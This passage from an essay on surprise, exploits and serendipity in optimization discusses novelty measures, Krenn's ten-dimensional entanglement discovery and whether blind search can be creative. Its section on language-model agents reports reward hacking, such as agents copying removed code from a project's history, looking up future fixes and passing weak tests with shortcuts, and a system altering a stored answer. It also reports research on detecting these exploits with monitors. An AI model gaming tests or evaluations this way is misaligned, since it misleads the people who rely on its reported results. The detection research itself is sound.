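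The surprising speed gives her a reason to test the animal, but to identify the cause she needs an observation that the two explanations predict differently. If she suspects a bug like the one behind Sims's twitching swimmers, she might run the animal again with a finer approximation of motion. The speed might have a 0.9 probability of persisting if the cause is a better gait, but only 0.1 if it is a bug. If it does persist, the odds become nine to one in favour of the gait.

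### Learning, context and typicality

Other measures try to capture more of what people mean by an interesting surprise. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress. Let L(h) be the number of bits the agent needs to store its history of observations, *h*, using its current model of the world. If learning improves the model, the agent's progress is

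L_before(h) − L_after(h).

Both terms use the same history, so progress is positive only if the agent has found a regularity it had missed. The agent makes no progress on static, which has no pattern to find, or on a pattern it already knows. The expectations come entirely from the agent.

But a bug is also a regularity. Once the hide-and-seek agents could predict that gripping the box beneath them would move it, they could in principle have stored their experience of surfing more compactly, just as they could after learning how ramps work. Compression progress distinguishes learnable patterns from noise, and most successful exploits are learnable.

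Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher, who study creativity in design, treat surprise as the violation of an expectation. The expectations come from a model of existing designs, which stands in for an observer who knows the field. One way to write the idea is to compare how common a feature *f* is in general with how common it is in its context *c*:

log₂ [P(f) / P(f | c)].

Suppose one in ten simulated animals is fast, but only one in a thousand of those whose torso touches the ground is fast. A fast animal with its torso on the ground then scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, although neither speed nor a low torso is especially rare. This measure would pick out both the humanoid that slid on its hips and a fast crawl that the designers welcomed.

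In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007), Graeme Ritchie avoids surprise and asks for two ratings of each result. One is typicality, or how good an example the result is of its kind, which does the same job as the acceptability function in the formal version of Boden's theory. The other is value. His criteria are averages and proportions calculated from these ratings for the whole set of results, R. One of them compares the valuable results that are untypical with the valuable results that are typical:

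|valuable and untypical results in R| / |valuable and typical results in R|.

Another uses the inspiring set, I, which contains the existing works that guided the people who wrote the program. The proportion of results that are new relative to these works is

1 − |I ∩ R| / |R|.

The typicality ratings reflect the raters' norms, and the inspiring set reflects what the programmers knew. Neither depends on what the optimizer predicted.

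Of the measures described here, only Ritchie's include value, so only they can treat an exploit and a discovery differently. Whether they do depends on who rates the value. In the earlier example of five gaits, if value is judged by the objective, the search found one valuable typical gait (the gallop) and three valuable untypical ones (the topple, the glide and the crawl), so the first ratio is 3. If value is judged by designer intent, only the gallop and the crawl are valuable, and the ratio falls to 1. A researcher who used the objective to rate value would therefore conclude that the exploits had made the program more creative.

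### Flowers, waves and false labels

When designers make novelty the objective, an optimizer can exploit the novelty score. Peter Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, trained a reinforcement learner to play Pokemon Red. A substantial reward, such as the badge for defeating a gym leader, may take tens of thousands of actions to earn, so Whidden gave the agent a smaller reward for each new screen it saw. At every step, his program compared the screen with an index of shrunken screenshots. If none matched within a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and added the screen to the index.

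The reward soon got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, among animated flowers, moving water and people walking about. These moved independently, so their combinations kept producing screens that were not in the index. Watching them was an easier way to earn novelty rewards than travelling to the next town. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold so that the animations alone no longer made a screen count as new.

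The agent stayed by the flowers because they scored high on novelty, so an alarm based on the same score would have been useless. Whidden identified the exploit by looking at where the agent was stuck and comparing this with his goal, which was for it to travel. A player who had never seen the game might also stop to look at the water, but would soon understand the animation and move on. A reward for compression progress would partly reproduce this behavior, because it would run out once the agent could predict the flowers.

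Dharna and colleagues call the episode an example of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an unpredictable stimulus traps a curious agent. They consider giving the agent a description of the scene, such as "flowers are present", instead of raw pixels. This would remove this trap, but they suspect the agent might then look for ways to produce novelty in the descriptions.

ACES, a system that Pourcel and colleagues built to generate varied programming puzzles, shows that descriptions can be wrong. One language model wrote the puzzles, a second labelled the skills each required, and the system tried to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed tree traversal and other skills as required, although the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model copied these skills into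 its labels. Most of the archive filled up, and the puzzles were very diverse by the system's own measure. The researchers then showed the second model the code without the comments.

### Fireballs that never came

Novelty is more informative about exploits when the simulator is itself learned. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that learned to play part of the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. In the real game, monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the player tries to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller using only these predictions.

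In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually succeeds by visiting states far from the training data, where the predictive network is wrong. The controller also had access to the network's hidden states, which made the network's weaknesses easier to find.

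They made cheating harder by adjusting a setting called temperature, which controls how random the predictions are. The table gives the average number of time steps the controller survived in the learned model and in the real game. A controller acting at random survived an average of 210 steps in the real game, and the researchers considered the task solved above 750.

| Temperature | Learned model | Real game |
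|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Distance from the training data can flag the vanishing fireballs because the network learned the game from those data. Where the data contain few examples, the network's predictions have little basis, so a high score there deserves less trust. A handwritten simulator has no training data, and its errors need not be in unusual places. Box surfing, for example, came from a rule about forces that applied everywhere in the playground.

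Even in a learned model, a behaviour's distance from the training data shows only that its score is unreliable, and the behaviour may still be good. By staying alive longer, a skilled player will reach situations that random play rarely produces, and a strict alarm would flag her too. Ha and Schmidhuber checked by running each controller in the real game. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better there than in the learned model, while the one trained at 0.10 did slightly worse than random actions.

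The failure at 0.10 also shows that what the alarm detects depends on whether it compares single frames or whole games. At that temperature the monsters never shot, whatever the controller did, because the network kept predicting the most likely continuation and never switched to one with a fireball. Frames without fireballs are presumably common in the recorded games, so an alarm that checked one frame at a time could easily miss the problem. An alarm that checked whole games might flag a long game without a single fireball as very unusual.

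For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the agent for reaching states in the real environment that the network predicts badly, since data from those states could improve the network. When the agent is playing in the network's learned version of the game instead, poor prediction is a good reason to suspect an exploit.

### Finding exploits by comparing agents

Researchers have recently used anomalies to look for exploits by language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as fixing software by writing and running code. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare groups of agents, such as different models on the same benchmark. Their tool breaks each agent's work into single actions, has a language model summarize them, and places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map. If f_g(p) is the density of group *g*'s actions at a point *p*, and there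 are K groups, the tool highlights places where the following difference is large:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{g′≠g} f_{g′}(p).

The tool uses the behaviour of the other groups in place of an expectation. A person has to read any unusual action and decide whether it is wrong.

On the Commit0 benchmark, agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's designers removed from a project. The tool highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's history. The original code was still there, and the model had copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, which confirmed what the reviewers had inferred from reading the actions.

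Zhong and colleagues measure how many actions a reviewer must look at before reaching the first confirmed exploit. They do not report false-positive rates, because their tool only suggests what to read. The table compares the full tool with a version that always chooses the action farthest from those already chosen, and with random order. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The last column covers iQuest, a model that looked up future fixes in a project's history on the benchmark SWE-bench.

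| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Choosing by distance alone is close to Novelty Search with *k* set to 1, and on average it did worse than random order. The researchers explain that an exploit may be rare among other agents but common in the group that uses it, where it forms a dense cluster. A search for isolated outliers misses such a cluster. For the same reason, the tool loses its advantage if every group uses the exploit equally often, and it may miss an exploit that occurs in only one run.

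Surprise also depends on whose expectations the reviewer uses. Zhong and colleagues showed a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, an agent looking up a fix in the project's history. The model labelled this a routine step and identified the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. Programmers do routinely look at a project's history, which is cheating only when the task is to work out the fix independently.

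The researchers also added six example exploits from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of language models that monitor other agents. They scored the monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest attempt. The weakest monitor improved from 0.619 to 0.684, but the strongest fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the strongest monitor's detection rate fell from 86 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on similar kinds of exploits.

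Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether language models detect exploits better when they can compare several attempts. They had a model write 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest, and three software engineers checked the labels. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of exploits a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it saw sessions one at a time and 63 percent when it saw them in groups. It did better when more of the group was honest, so the method needs honest attempts as well as people to check the labels.

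Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, looked for answers that took unusually little effort. They trained models on mathematics problems in which, for example, the problem's identification number was secretly the answer. To test a response, they cut off the written reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. If the model could earn the reward after a small part of the reasoning, it had probably not needed the rest. They classified a response as an exploit if it reached the reward earlier than the model typically did before training.

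In one experiment, this method achieved an F1 score of nearly 1.0 on mathematics and about 0.6 on programming. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 on mathematics and below 0.1 on programming. Two simpler signs of unusual behaviour, the length of the reasoning and the KL loss, were similar whether or not a model was exploiting a loophole. The KL loss measures how far training has moved a model from a reference version, using the same kind of divergence as Bayesian surprise.

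Low effort can also be a sign of insight. A pupil who notices that the numbers from 1 to 100 form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101, can find their sum much sooner than one who adds them in order. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may know an answer early and carry on writing, which would make honest work look suspicious. They labeled the exploits separately, by replacing the hidden answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model now failed, since a model that had worked out the answer would still get it right.

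Other projects have also had to look beyond the score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses the problem that genuine and exploitative responses can both earn high rewards, so its detector checks the direction of a change as well as its size. A response is suspicious if it earns a higher reward than the response marked as preferred in the data, but differs from it in ways that don't match the preferences recorded for similar responses. This resembles checking which hypothesis gained support, and it requires those recorded preferences.

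Such evidence is expensive to collect. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) used three experts to label 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes, but labelling the other 13,091 would have cost too much. In 18.3 percent of the unlabelled episodes, only one or two of the detectors raised an alarm, and there were no expert labels to show which detectors were right.

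Detectors can do well without measuring novelty. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares language models as detectors of exploits, and the best three reached an AUC of 0.96. The false-positive rate was 2.2 percent for a Gemini model but 35.3 percent for GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector. If one attempt in a hundred is an exploit, even the lower rate would produce about two false alarms for every real exploit, so someone would still have to examine each flagged attempt.

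A common check is to run a program on tests the agent has not seen, since a solution that exploits the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, used this check and found that it also flagged some honest solutions that did not generalize. In three other cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that did not solve the general problem but passed both sets of tests, because the hidden tests were as poorly chosen as the visible ones.

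## Serendipity: when an unintended result is valued later

A hidden test can show that a solution fails its intended task, but it can't rule out that someone will later want the solution for something else. In 1754 Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" after a tale about three princes who, by accident and sagacity, kept discovering things they were not looking for. Serendipity requires both a valuable result that nobody sought and someone with the sagacity to see its worth and put it to use.

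### An accident and someone to notice it

The sociologist Robert Merton, who brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s, wrote of an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that leads to a new theory or extends an old one. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) explains that the datum is unanticipated because it turns up while someone is testing an unrelated hypothesis, anomalous because it conflicts with existing theory or established facts, and strategic when its implications suggest new theory. Sims's twitching swimmers were unanticipated and anomalous, but strategic only for people who write simulators.

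Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted examples from Merton's archive and other sources into four types, based on whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and which problem the result solved.

| Type | Search | Problem solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Aimed at a problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | After ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Charles Goodyear accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
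| Walpolian | Aimed at a problem | A different problem | Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina when trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Bushian | No particular problem | One that already existed | A chemist studying the general properties of sugar noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | One that nobody had yet posed | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask whose fragments held together, and later used the idea for safety glass in cars |

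Most optimizers have an objective, so their lucky results will usually be Mertonian or Walpolian. An algorithm such as Novelty Search, which rewards any new behaviour, could also produce the other two types.

Alison Pease, Joseph Corneli and other researchers who model serendipity in computers divide a serendipitous episode into four parts: a trigger, a prepared observer, a bridge that links them, and a result of value. *Serendipity in computational systems* applies this scheme to GAmprovising, a program that evolves musical improvisers. Mutation, crossover and the user's input supply the trigger. The musical concepts built into the program count as its preparation, but people rate how novel and appropriate the music is.

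Optimizers are generally good at supplying triggers because they try so many candidates, but they usually lack an observer who can tell that a result is odd or that it would be useful for a purpose the score doesn't measure. Without one, the search may discard a low-scoring candidate that would have solved a different problem, or keep an exploit without flagging it as odd.

Pek van Andel, whom Corneli and colleagues quote, thinks this division of labour is unavoidable. He says a programmer can only make the system alert its user when something unforeseen happens, and the user must do the rest. Corneli and colleagues reply that nobody can produce serendipity on demand in people either, but a designer can make it more likely. Their model splits the observer's work into phases such as attention, interest and explanation, which a programmer could try to build one by one. They accept that they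 can still only speculate about whether this would lead to more or better discoveries.

### A tenth dimension

In March 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student working with the physicist Anton Zeilinger, set a program to search for new quantum optics experiments that would produce complex forms of entanglement, a link between particles that cannot be captured by describing each particle separately. His account to Dharna and colleagues uses colours to explain the dimensions of entanglement. If two photons are either both red or both green, their entanglement has two dimensions, and adding "both blue" as a third possibility makes three.

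The program, called Melvin, could calculate how each piece of equipment in the laboratory would change the light. It combined the pieces at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported any state in which all the photons were maximally entangled. It also added useful arrangements to its toolbox for use in later designs.

Krenn let the program use two crystals, each of which could turn laser light into pairs of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. He expected one pair from each crystal. Since each pair had three possible joint states, he took the upper limit to be

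3 × 3 = 9.

When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions.

It took him and Zeilinger several days of discussion to see how. Krenn's calculation assumed that each crystal fired once. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Entanglement by Path Identity* that the design also used the cases in which one crystal fired twice and the other not at all. If nothing in the apparatus reveals which of these happened, they all contribute to one quantum state. The crystal the photons came from is then a degree of freedom in addition to colour, so the limit of nine no longer applies.

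The program had rediscovered a technique that Leonard Mandel's group published in 1991, though Krenn had not known about it. They overlapped one path from each of two crystals, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon in the shared path had come from. According to Krenn and colleagues, nobody had yet investigated the technique as a way to generate entanglement, although a common source of entangled photon pairs turned out to be a simple special case of it.

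The researchers checked their explanation by changing what the program could use. When they let it overlap the paths of several crystals but took away beam splitters and most other equipment, it still found high-dimensional states. They then limited it to horizontal (H) and vertical (V) polarizations, and it again found solutions, which were simple enough for them to see the general principle.

One of their designs shows how it works. Crystal 1 sends a horizontal pair along paths a and c, and crystal 2 sends one along b and d. Crystal 3 sends a vertical pair along c and d, and crystal 4 sends one along a and b. When two pairs appear, the state (leaving out constants) is

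(|H_a, H_c⟩ + |H_b, H_d⟩ + |V_c, V_d⟩ + |V_a, V_b⟩)².

The experimenters count only the cases with one photon in every path. Crystals 1 and 3 together put two photons in path c and none in b, so that combination doesn't count. Only crystals 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, fill all four paths, which leaves

(1/√2)(|H, H, H, H⟩ + |V, V, V, V⟩).

The four photons are now entangled, although none of the crystals produced an entangled pair.

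Krenn's group then counted the ways to combine larger numbers of photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked up the sequence in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found a match in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The same numbers count the ways to schedule a tournament of two, four, six or eight players in which everyone plays in every round and each pair meets once, ignoring the order of the rounds. In the experiments, the paths correspond to the players and the crystals to their matches.

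Physicists can now translate a question about an experiment into graph theory, answer it there and translate the answer back. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that people have used the graphs to make several further discoveries, and that several groups have confirmed some of the predictions in the laboratory. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reported a laboratory demonstration of the technique itself. The subtitle of *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021) is "The awakening of a sleeping beauty", a name for research that attracts little attention for years before others take it up.

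### Exploit, error or discovery?

When Krenn first saw the number ten, he had good reason to suspect a mistake. A bug in his simulator could have produced an impossible state, just as accumulated errors in approximating motion had produced impossible swimmers for Sims. The result would then have been an exploit, because it would have met the program's criterion without giving him a working experiment.

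If the physics was right, however, the result was a discovery. Krenn had predicted that the program would not exceed nine dimensions, but he had not wanted to stop it from doing so, because he was looking for complex entanglement and would have welcomed more. His case differs from that of the tokamak controller, which worked but used coils that the physicists would have ruled out.

The answer therefore depended on how real crystals behave, which was already fixed on the first day, though Krenn couldn't yet know it. Writing "unclassified" in his notebook would have been right only as a description of what he knew.

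His ignorance also contributed to the discovery. A physicist who knew Mandel's experiment well might have expected more than nine dimensions and passed over the result. Yaqub points out that an event must contrast with a theoretical expectation to be serendipitous, and here the expectation was wrong. The program had no such expectation, so it processed ten like any other number that met its criterion.

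How a discovery is classified can depend on the period one considers. By Yaqub's classification, the ten-dimensional state was Mertonian at first, since it gave Krenn what he was looking for by a route he had not foreseen. The later link to graph theory looks more Walpolian, because it helped with problems he had not set out to solve. Yaqub finds the same difficulty in classifying Teflon. Roy Plunkett was looking for a non-toxic refrigerant and found a polymer that was too expensive to use. The developers of the atomic bomb later used it for gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas, and its use in cookware and spacesuits came decades afterwards.

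### When does the value begin?

Such cases can be described as slow recognition of value that was there from the start. This fits the case of Scott, a student who wrote in his master's dissertation that the pancreas releases a substance that regulates how the body uses sugar. His supervisor did not take the finding seriously and altered the article before publication. According to Yaqub, the supervisor later wrote to Scott and accepted much of the blame for discouraging him. Diabetes was already a serious disease, so it would be strange to say that Scott's finding had no value until someone else followed it up.

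Teflon is harder to describe this way. It could always resist corrosive gas, but at first nobody needed a gasket made of it. If something has value whenever it could be useful in some possible future, then almost everything has value, including a random string of letters that someone might one day use as a password.

If we said instead that later use confers the value, a result that nobody picked up would be worthless by definition, however good it was. If two laboratories obtained the same ten-dimensional state on the same day, and one burned down before anyone read the output, only the other laboratory's design would have any value, even though the two designs were identical.

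A case from Dharna and colleagues also counts against this view. The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine-learning papers, proposed studying "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalize, by tracking how complex a description the network needs. Months later, human researchers independently published effectively the same idea, with more depth and better execution. Their work suggests that the idea had been worth pursuing. The case is weak evidence about the system, though, because this was one paper among hundreds, and Jeff Clune, who pointed out the resemblance, helped to build the system.

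A more workable rule is to ask whether the purpose existed when the result appeared. Scott's finding and Krenn's state served purposes that people already had, so they were valuable even before anyone recognised it. Teflon became valuable as a gasket when somebody needed one. Some cases remain borderline, since people may have a need for years before they can state it.

When a bug becomes a feature, the standard used to judge it changes. Yaqub describes how Wilson Greatbatch and a physician were trying to record heartbeats when Greatbatch picked up the wrong resistor. The device imitated a heartbeat instead of recording one, and it became the pacemaker. It was still a failure as a recorder, but it was valuable as a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

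Whether a result is an exploit depends on the intent behind the run that produced it, and a later change of mind doesn't alter that. If an animator had later used Sims's toppling tower as a comic character, it would have become useful to her, but it would still have been an exploit of the fitness function that Sims wrote for walking. If she then bred more creatures to fall over, the new ones would not be exploits, because she intended them to fall.

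### Who gets the credit?

Another response to late success is to credit the observer. At a lecture in 1912, about 500 people watched William Ramsay pass electricity through his newly discovered gases to show their colours. According to Yaqub, only Georges Claude realised that the glow could be sold as lighting. It seems right to credit Claude with the neon light, but doing so is compatible with either view of when the glow became valuable.

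Krenn gives his program more credit. He says that none of the paper's co-authors invented its theoretical idea and that they "just analysed what the computer has shown to us". This seems to understate their later work, since they generalized the technique and found the link to graph theory themselves. But the program's contribution was more than an accident, because it picked out the state by a criterion Krenn had given it, from a search that covered 100 million experiments according to the paper's acknowledgements. The philosopher Samantha Copeland criticises accounts that place all the important steps of a discovery in the mind, because they neglect the chance encounter itself. Here that encounter was with the program's output, on which Krenn's analysis depended.

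FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described by Dharna and colleagues, shows how much the value of an unintended result can depend on someone noticing it. A language model writes and edits programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them. The researchers used it to look for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed that some high-scoring programs gave the same priority to points that differed only by a cyclic rearrangement of their coordinates, a symmetry nobody had asked for. They guessed that larger symmetric solutions existed, restricted the search to them, and obtained the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound for cap sets.

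The same system also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. No one had requested the symmetry or the tampering, and the evaluator did not measure whether either was interesting. The researchers followed up the symmetry because they could see a mathematical reason it might help.

### Why anecdotes give no rate

If laboratories knew how often unintended results prove valuable, they could decide how long to study one before fixing the bug and starting again. But researchers publish anecdotes because they are striking, and valuable accidents are more striking than most, so published anecdotes probably overstate how often accidents prove valuable.

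Suppose, with invented numbers, that optimizers produce 1,000 unintended results, of which 10 prove valuable. Researchers publish 8 of the valuable ones and 20 of the other 990 because they are funny or alarming. The share of valuable results among the published stories is

8 / (8 + 20) ≈ 29 percent,

while the true rate is 1 percent. Now suppose there were only 100 unintended results, again with 10 valuable ones, and researchers published the same 28 stories. The true rate would be 10 percent, but the literature would look exactly the same. Collecting more stories doesn't help unless we also know how many results went unpublished.

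To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many of Melvin's other outputs looked impossible and how many of those came from bugs. We can't use the 100 million experiments it searched as the total, because most were presumably neither surprising nor entangled in the way Krenn wanted.

Selection can also hide valuable results. Dharna and colleagues remark that most of the surprises they describe before turning to science were problems researchers had to fix before rerunning their experiments. Someone who fixes a bug at once may never learn whether the behaviour had another use. The published rate of serendipity could be too high because dull failures go unreported, while the true rate is lower than it might be because few people investigate.

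Older stories about scientific serendipity have similar problems. Yaqub collected 118 examples from Merton's papers and required only that they be plausible, which was enough to build a typology but not to measure anything. Merton suspected that many of the anecdotes were exaggerated, understated or legendary, and could not verify most of those he queried. Scientific papers tend to leave out dead ends, and some scientists play down luck in case it makes them look less competent. Others claim afterwards to have had a hunch. Nobody can check Kekulé's claim that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream.

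Even a well-documented case can lose details. Dharna and colleagues describe the ten-dimensional state as a superposition in which one crystal or the other produced all the photons. Krenn and colleagues' 2016 appendix also includes the possibility that each crystal fired once. The difference doesn't affect the main point, but it matters to anyone reproducing the calculation.

### What a log would need to record

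A laboratory could do better by recording unintended results as they occur, before anyone knows which will make a good story. For each result, the log would need:

- what the researchers expected, written down before the run, and the objective they used;
- the code, settings and random seed, so that someone else can reproduce the result;
- how many runs and candidates the search produced, how many a person inspected, and why this one attracted attention;
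- the first verdict, such as bug, exploit or promising, with the date, the person who gave it and the purpose by which she judged it;
- what the team did next, including how long they spent investigating, and any later use.

The team would also need a rule for counting results. If 10,000 creatures glide by exploiting the same physics bug, counting each one separately would make useful results look very rare, while counting them all as one result might hide a few that use the bug in different ways.

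Researchers could not investigate every entry thoroughly, and choosing the most promising ones would bring back the selection problem. They could instead draw a random sample and spend the same amount of time on each entry. This would give an estimate for that laboratory, that kind of optimizer and that amount of effort, though it would still miss anything nobody had noticed.

The follow-up would also have to be long. Mandel's group published its experiment in 1991 and Krenn's program found the ten-dimensional state in 2014, so a log closed after twenty years would not have included the connection with entanglement.

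## Can blind search be creative without agency or understanding?

Krenn's program reported a ten-dimensional state without understanding why physicists would want one. A sceptic can accept that the state was new, surprising and valuable but still deny that the program was creative, on the grounds that there was no one in it to have the idea. The same objection applies to Sims's tower and the CoastRunners boat. It assumes that creativity requires both agency, the capacity to act for a purpose, and understanding, some grasp of why the result is good.

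### What makes a search blind

A mutation is blind if its chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would help. Tall creatures scored well in Sims's simulation, but this did not make the program more likely to propose extra height. It did make tall creatures more likely to leave copies, so later mutations started from taller bodies. Because selection depends on the score, it can combine with blind mutation to move a population steadily in one direction.

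Many reinforcement learners improve by a different method. A policy-gradient learner has a policy with adjustable numbers, θ, and changes them in the direction that most increases the expected reward, J:

θ_new = θ + α ∇J(θ).

The gradient, ∇J, is the slope of the expected reward, and α sets the size of the step. Gradient descent is the same procedure for a score that designers want to lower, such as an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat earns 2 points by circling a lagoon and 1 by racing, and that it circles with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected reward is

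J = 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p,

and the slope of J with respect to θ is p(1 − p). If θ starts at 0, then p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. One step with α = 1 raises θ to 0.25 and p to about 0.56.

The objective determines the direction of this change, so the change isn't blind. But nothing in the calculation represents what the points are for. The arithmetic would be the same if the two options were medical treatments and the reward measured recovery. Having a direction also doesn't show that the process has a goal, just as a river's following the slope of the land doesn't show that it is trying to reach the sea.

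Policy-gradient learning is still partly blind. In practice, the program estimates the slope from actions the boat has tried, so it can't learn that circling earns reward until the boat has strayed into the lagoon.

### Blind variation in people

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that people also create by blind variation and selective retention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that he thought ideas occur to people without guidance from any knowledge of how useful they will be. People then judge the ideas' value, keeping some and discarding others. Campbell argued that real gains must come from "going beyond the limits of foresight". If someone already knew that an idea would work, having it would not add to what they knew.

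Dean Keith Simonton, another psychologist, developed the theory and made blindness a matter of degree. Using the quadratic formula is highly sighted, because anyone who applies it correctly knows in advance that it will give the right answer. Letting one's mind wander is much blinder. Simonton at first compared the theory to Darwinian evolution but later dropped the comparison as misleading.

He also found that the people who produced the most works were the most likely to produce works that lasted, and that their most productive years tended to be their best. We would expect this if creators can't tell beforehand which of their ideas will succeed, but also if talented people simply work harder.

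If Campbell is right, blind mutation is no reason to deny that an algorithm is creative, since people often generate ideas blindly too. However, in his theory, creators use their own judgement to select among their ideas. The chemist Linus Pauling said that to have good ideas you must have many, and learn which ones to throw away. Sims's program discarded slow creatures, but it had no way to learn that some of the fast ones should be discarded too. Campbell's theory therefore answers an objection to how optimizers produce candidates, but not to how they choose among them.

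### Design without a designer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued, most fully in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), that natural selection produces real design without a designer. On his view, a feature can exist for a good reason that nobody has ever thought of. A cuckoo chick gets all the food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, but it need not know this. Sims's tower was tall because height turns into speed when a creature falls, and this explained its success before anyone had worked it out.

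Boden also came to call nature creative, and in a 2015 article on artificial life she found all three of her kinds of creativity in biology. Some of her examples involved self-organization, in which parts interact to produce order without a plan. For instance, chemicals that react and spread through an embryo can form spots or stripes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she does not discuss agency as such, but her view implies that creativity does not require it.

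Currie and Turner accept that evolution is not an agent, but they argue that it has many of the characteristics, and much of the value, that people look for in creativity. They think little is lost by separating creativity from praiseworthiness, though that probably depends on why someone is asking. A committee that awards a prize for invention needs to consider praiseworthiness, while a biologist who wants to explain where new forms come from does not.

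### Silver's argument from small discoveries

AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, learned partly from 28.4 million moves in games between human professionals. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing against itself. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver says self-play constantly tries new strategies and adopts those that work well for the current version of the program. He argues that millions of these "micro discoveries" build on one another and eventually produce ideas that people have not had.

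Silver's evidence comes from joseki, the standard sequences of moves that Go players learn for the corners of the board. People had refined them over thousands of years. During 40 days of training, he says, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that humans played, then discarded some in favour of its own variations, which top players now study and use.

The rediscovery shows that the program could find good patterns without copying them, but those patterns were new only to the program and so at most P-creative. The variations it later preferred were also new to people. Human players adopted them, which is further evidence of their value because the program had not trained against those players.

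A simple calculation shows why small discoveries can achieve so much. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only when all of them are right. There are

2^20 = 1,048,576

settings, so guessing whole settings at random will usually take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Now suppose a meter shows how many switches are right. Someone can flip each switch once, undo any flip that lowers the reading, and open the lock after testing 20 flips. She needs no idea how the lock works.

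Silver's argument explains how a process without insight can reach results that chance would almost never produce. But a critic can accept this and still deny that opening the lock was creative. The argument also applies to exploits. Each extra metre of height raised the tower's score a little, so the tower also came from many small discoveries. If accumulating improvements makes self-play creative, it makes the process that evolved the tower creative as well.

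AlphaGo Zero was also less blind than a genetic algorithm, because it looked ahead by simulating continuations before choosing a move. The philosopher Marta Halina compares this search in AlphaGo to building scenarios in the mind. AlphaGo Zero's search could predict positions on the board, but not which joseki its training would lead it to prefer.

### The product of an agent

Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that a product is creative only if it is new, valuable and made in the right kind of way. That way must involve an agent, and in its simplest form their requirement is that the product be "the non-accidental result of agency". Gaut's example of an accident is someone who knocks paints onto a canvas and, through luck rather than creativity, produces a beautiful and original picture.

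They support the requirement with three arguments:

- If someone asks why a painting by Jackson Pollock is creative, a good answer will probably describe how he dripped and threw the paint and what he was trying to express.
- It sounds confused to say that *Guernica* is creative but that nobody is responsible for it.
- A world whose inhabitants made useful and beautiful things purely by instinct, as easily as people breathe, would contain no creativity.

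The idea behind these arguments is that "creative" is a term of praise, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for. Paul and Stokes grant that none of the arguments is conclusive alone. The *Guernica* argument may depend on our knowing that somebody painted it. "This circuit is a creative solution, though nobody thought of it" sounds odd but not obviously confused, and researchers who study artificial evolution say similar things.

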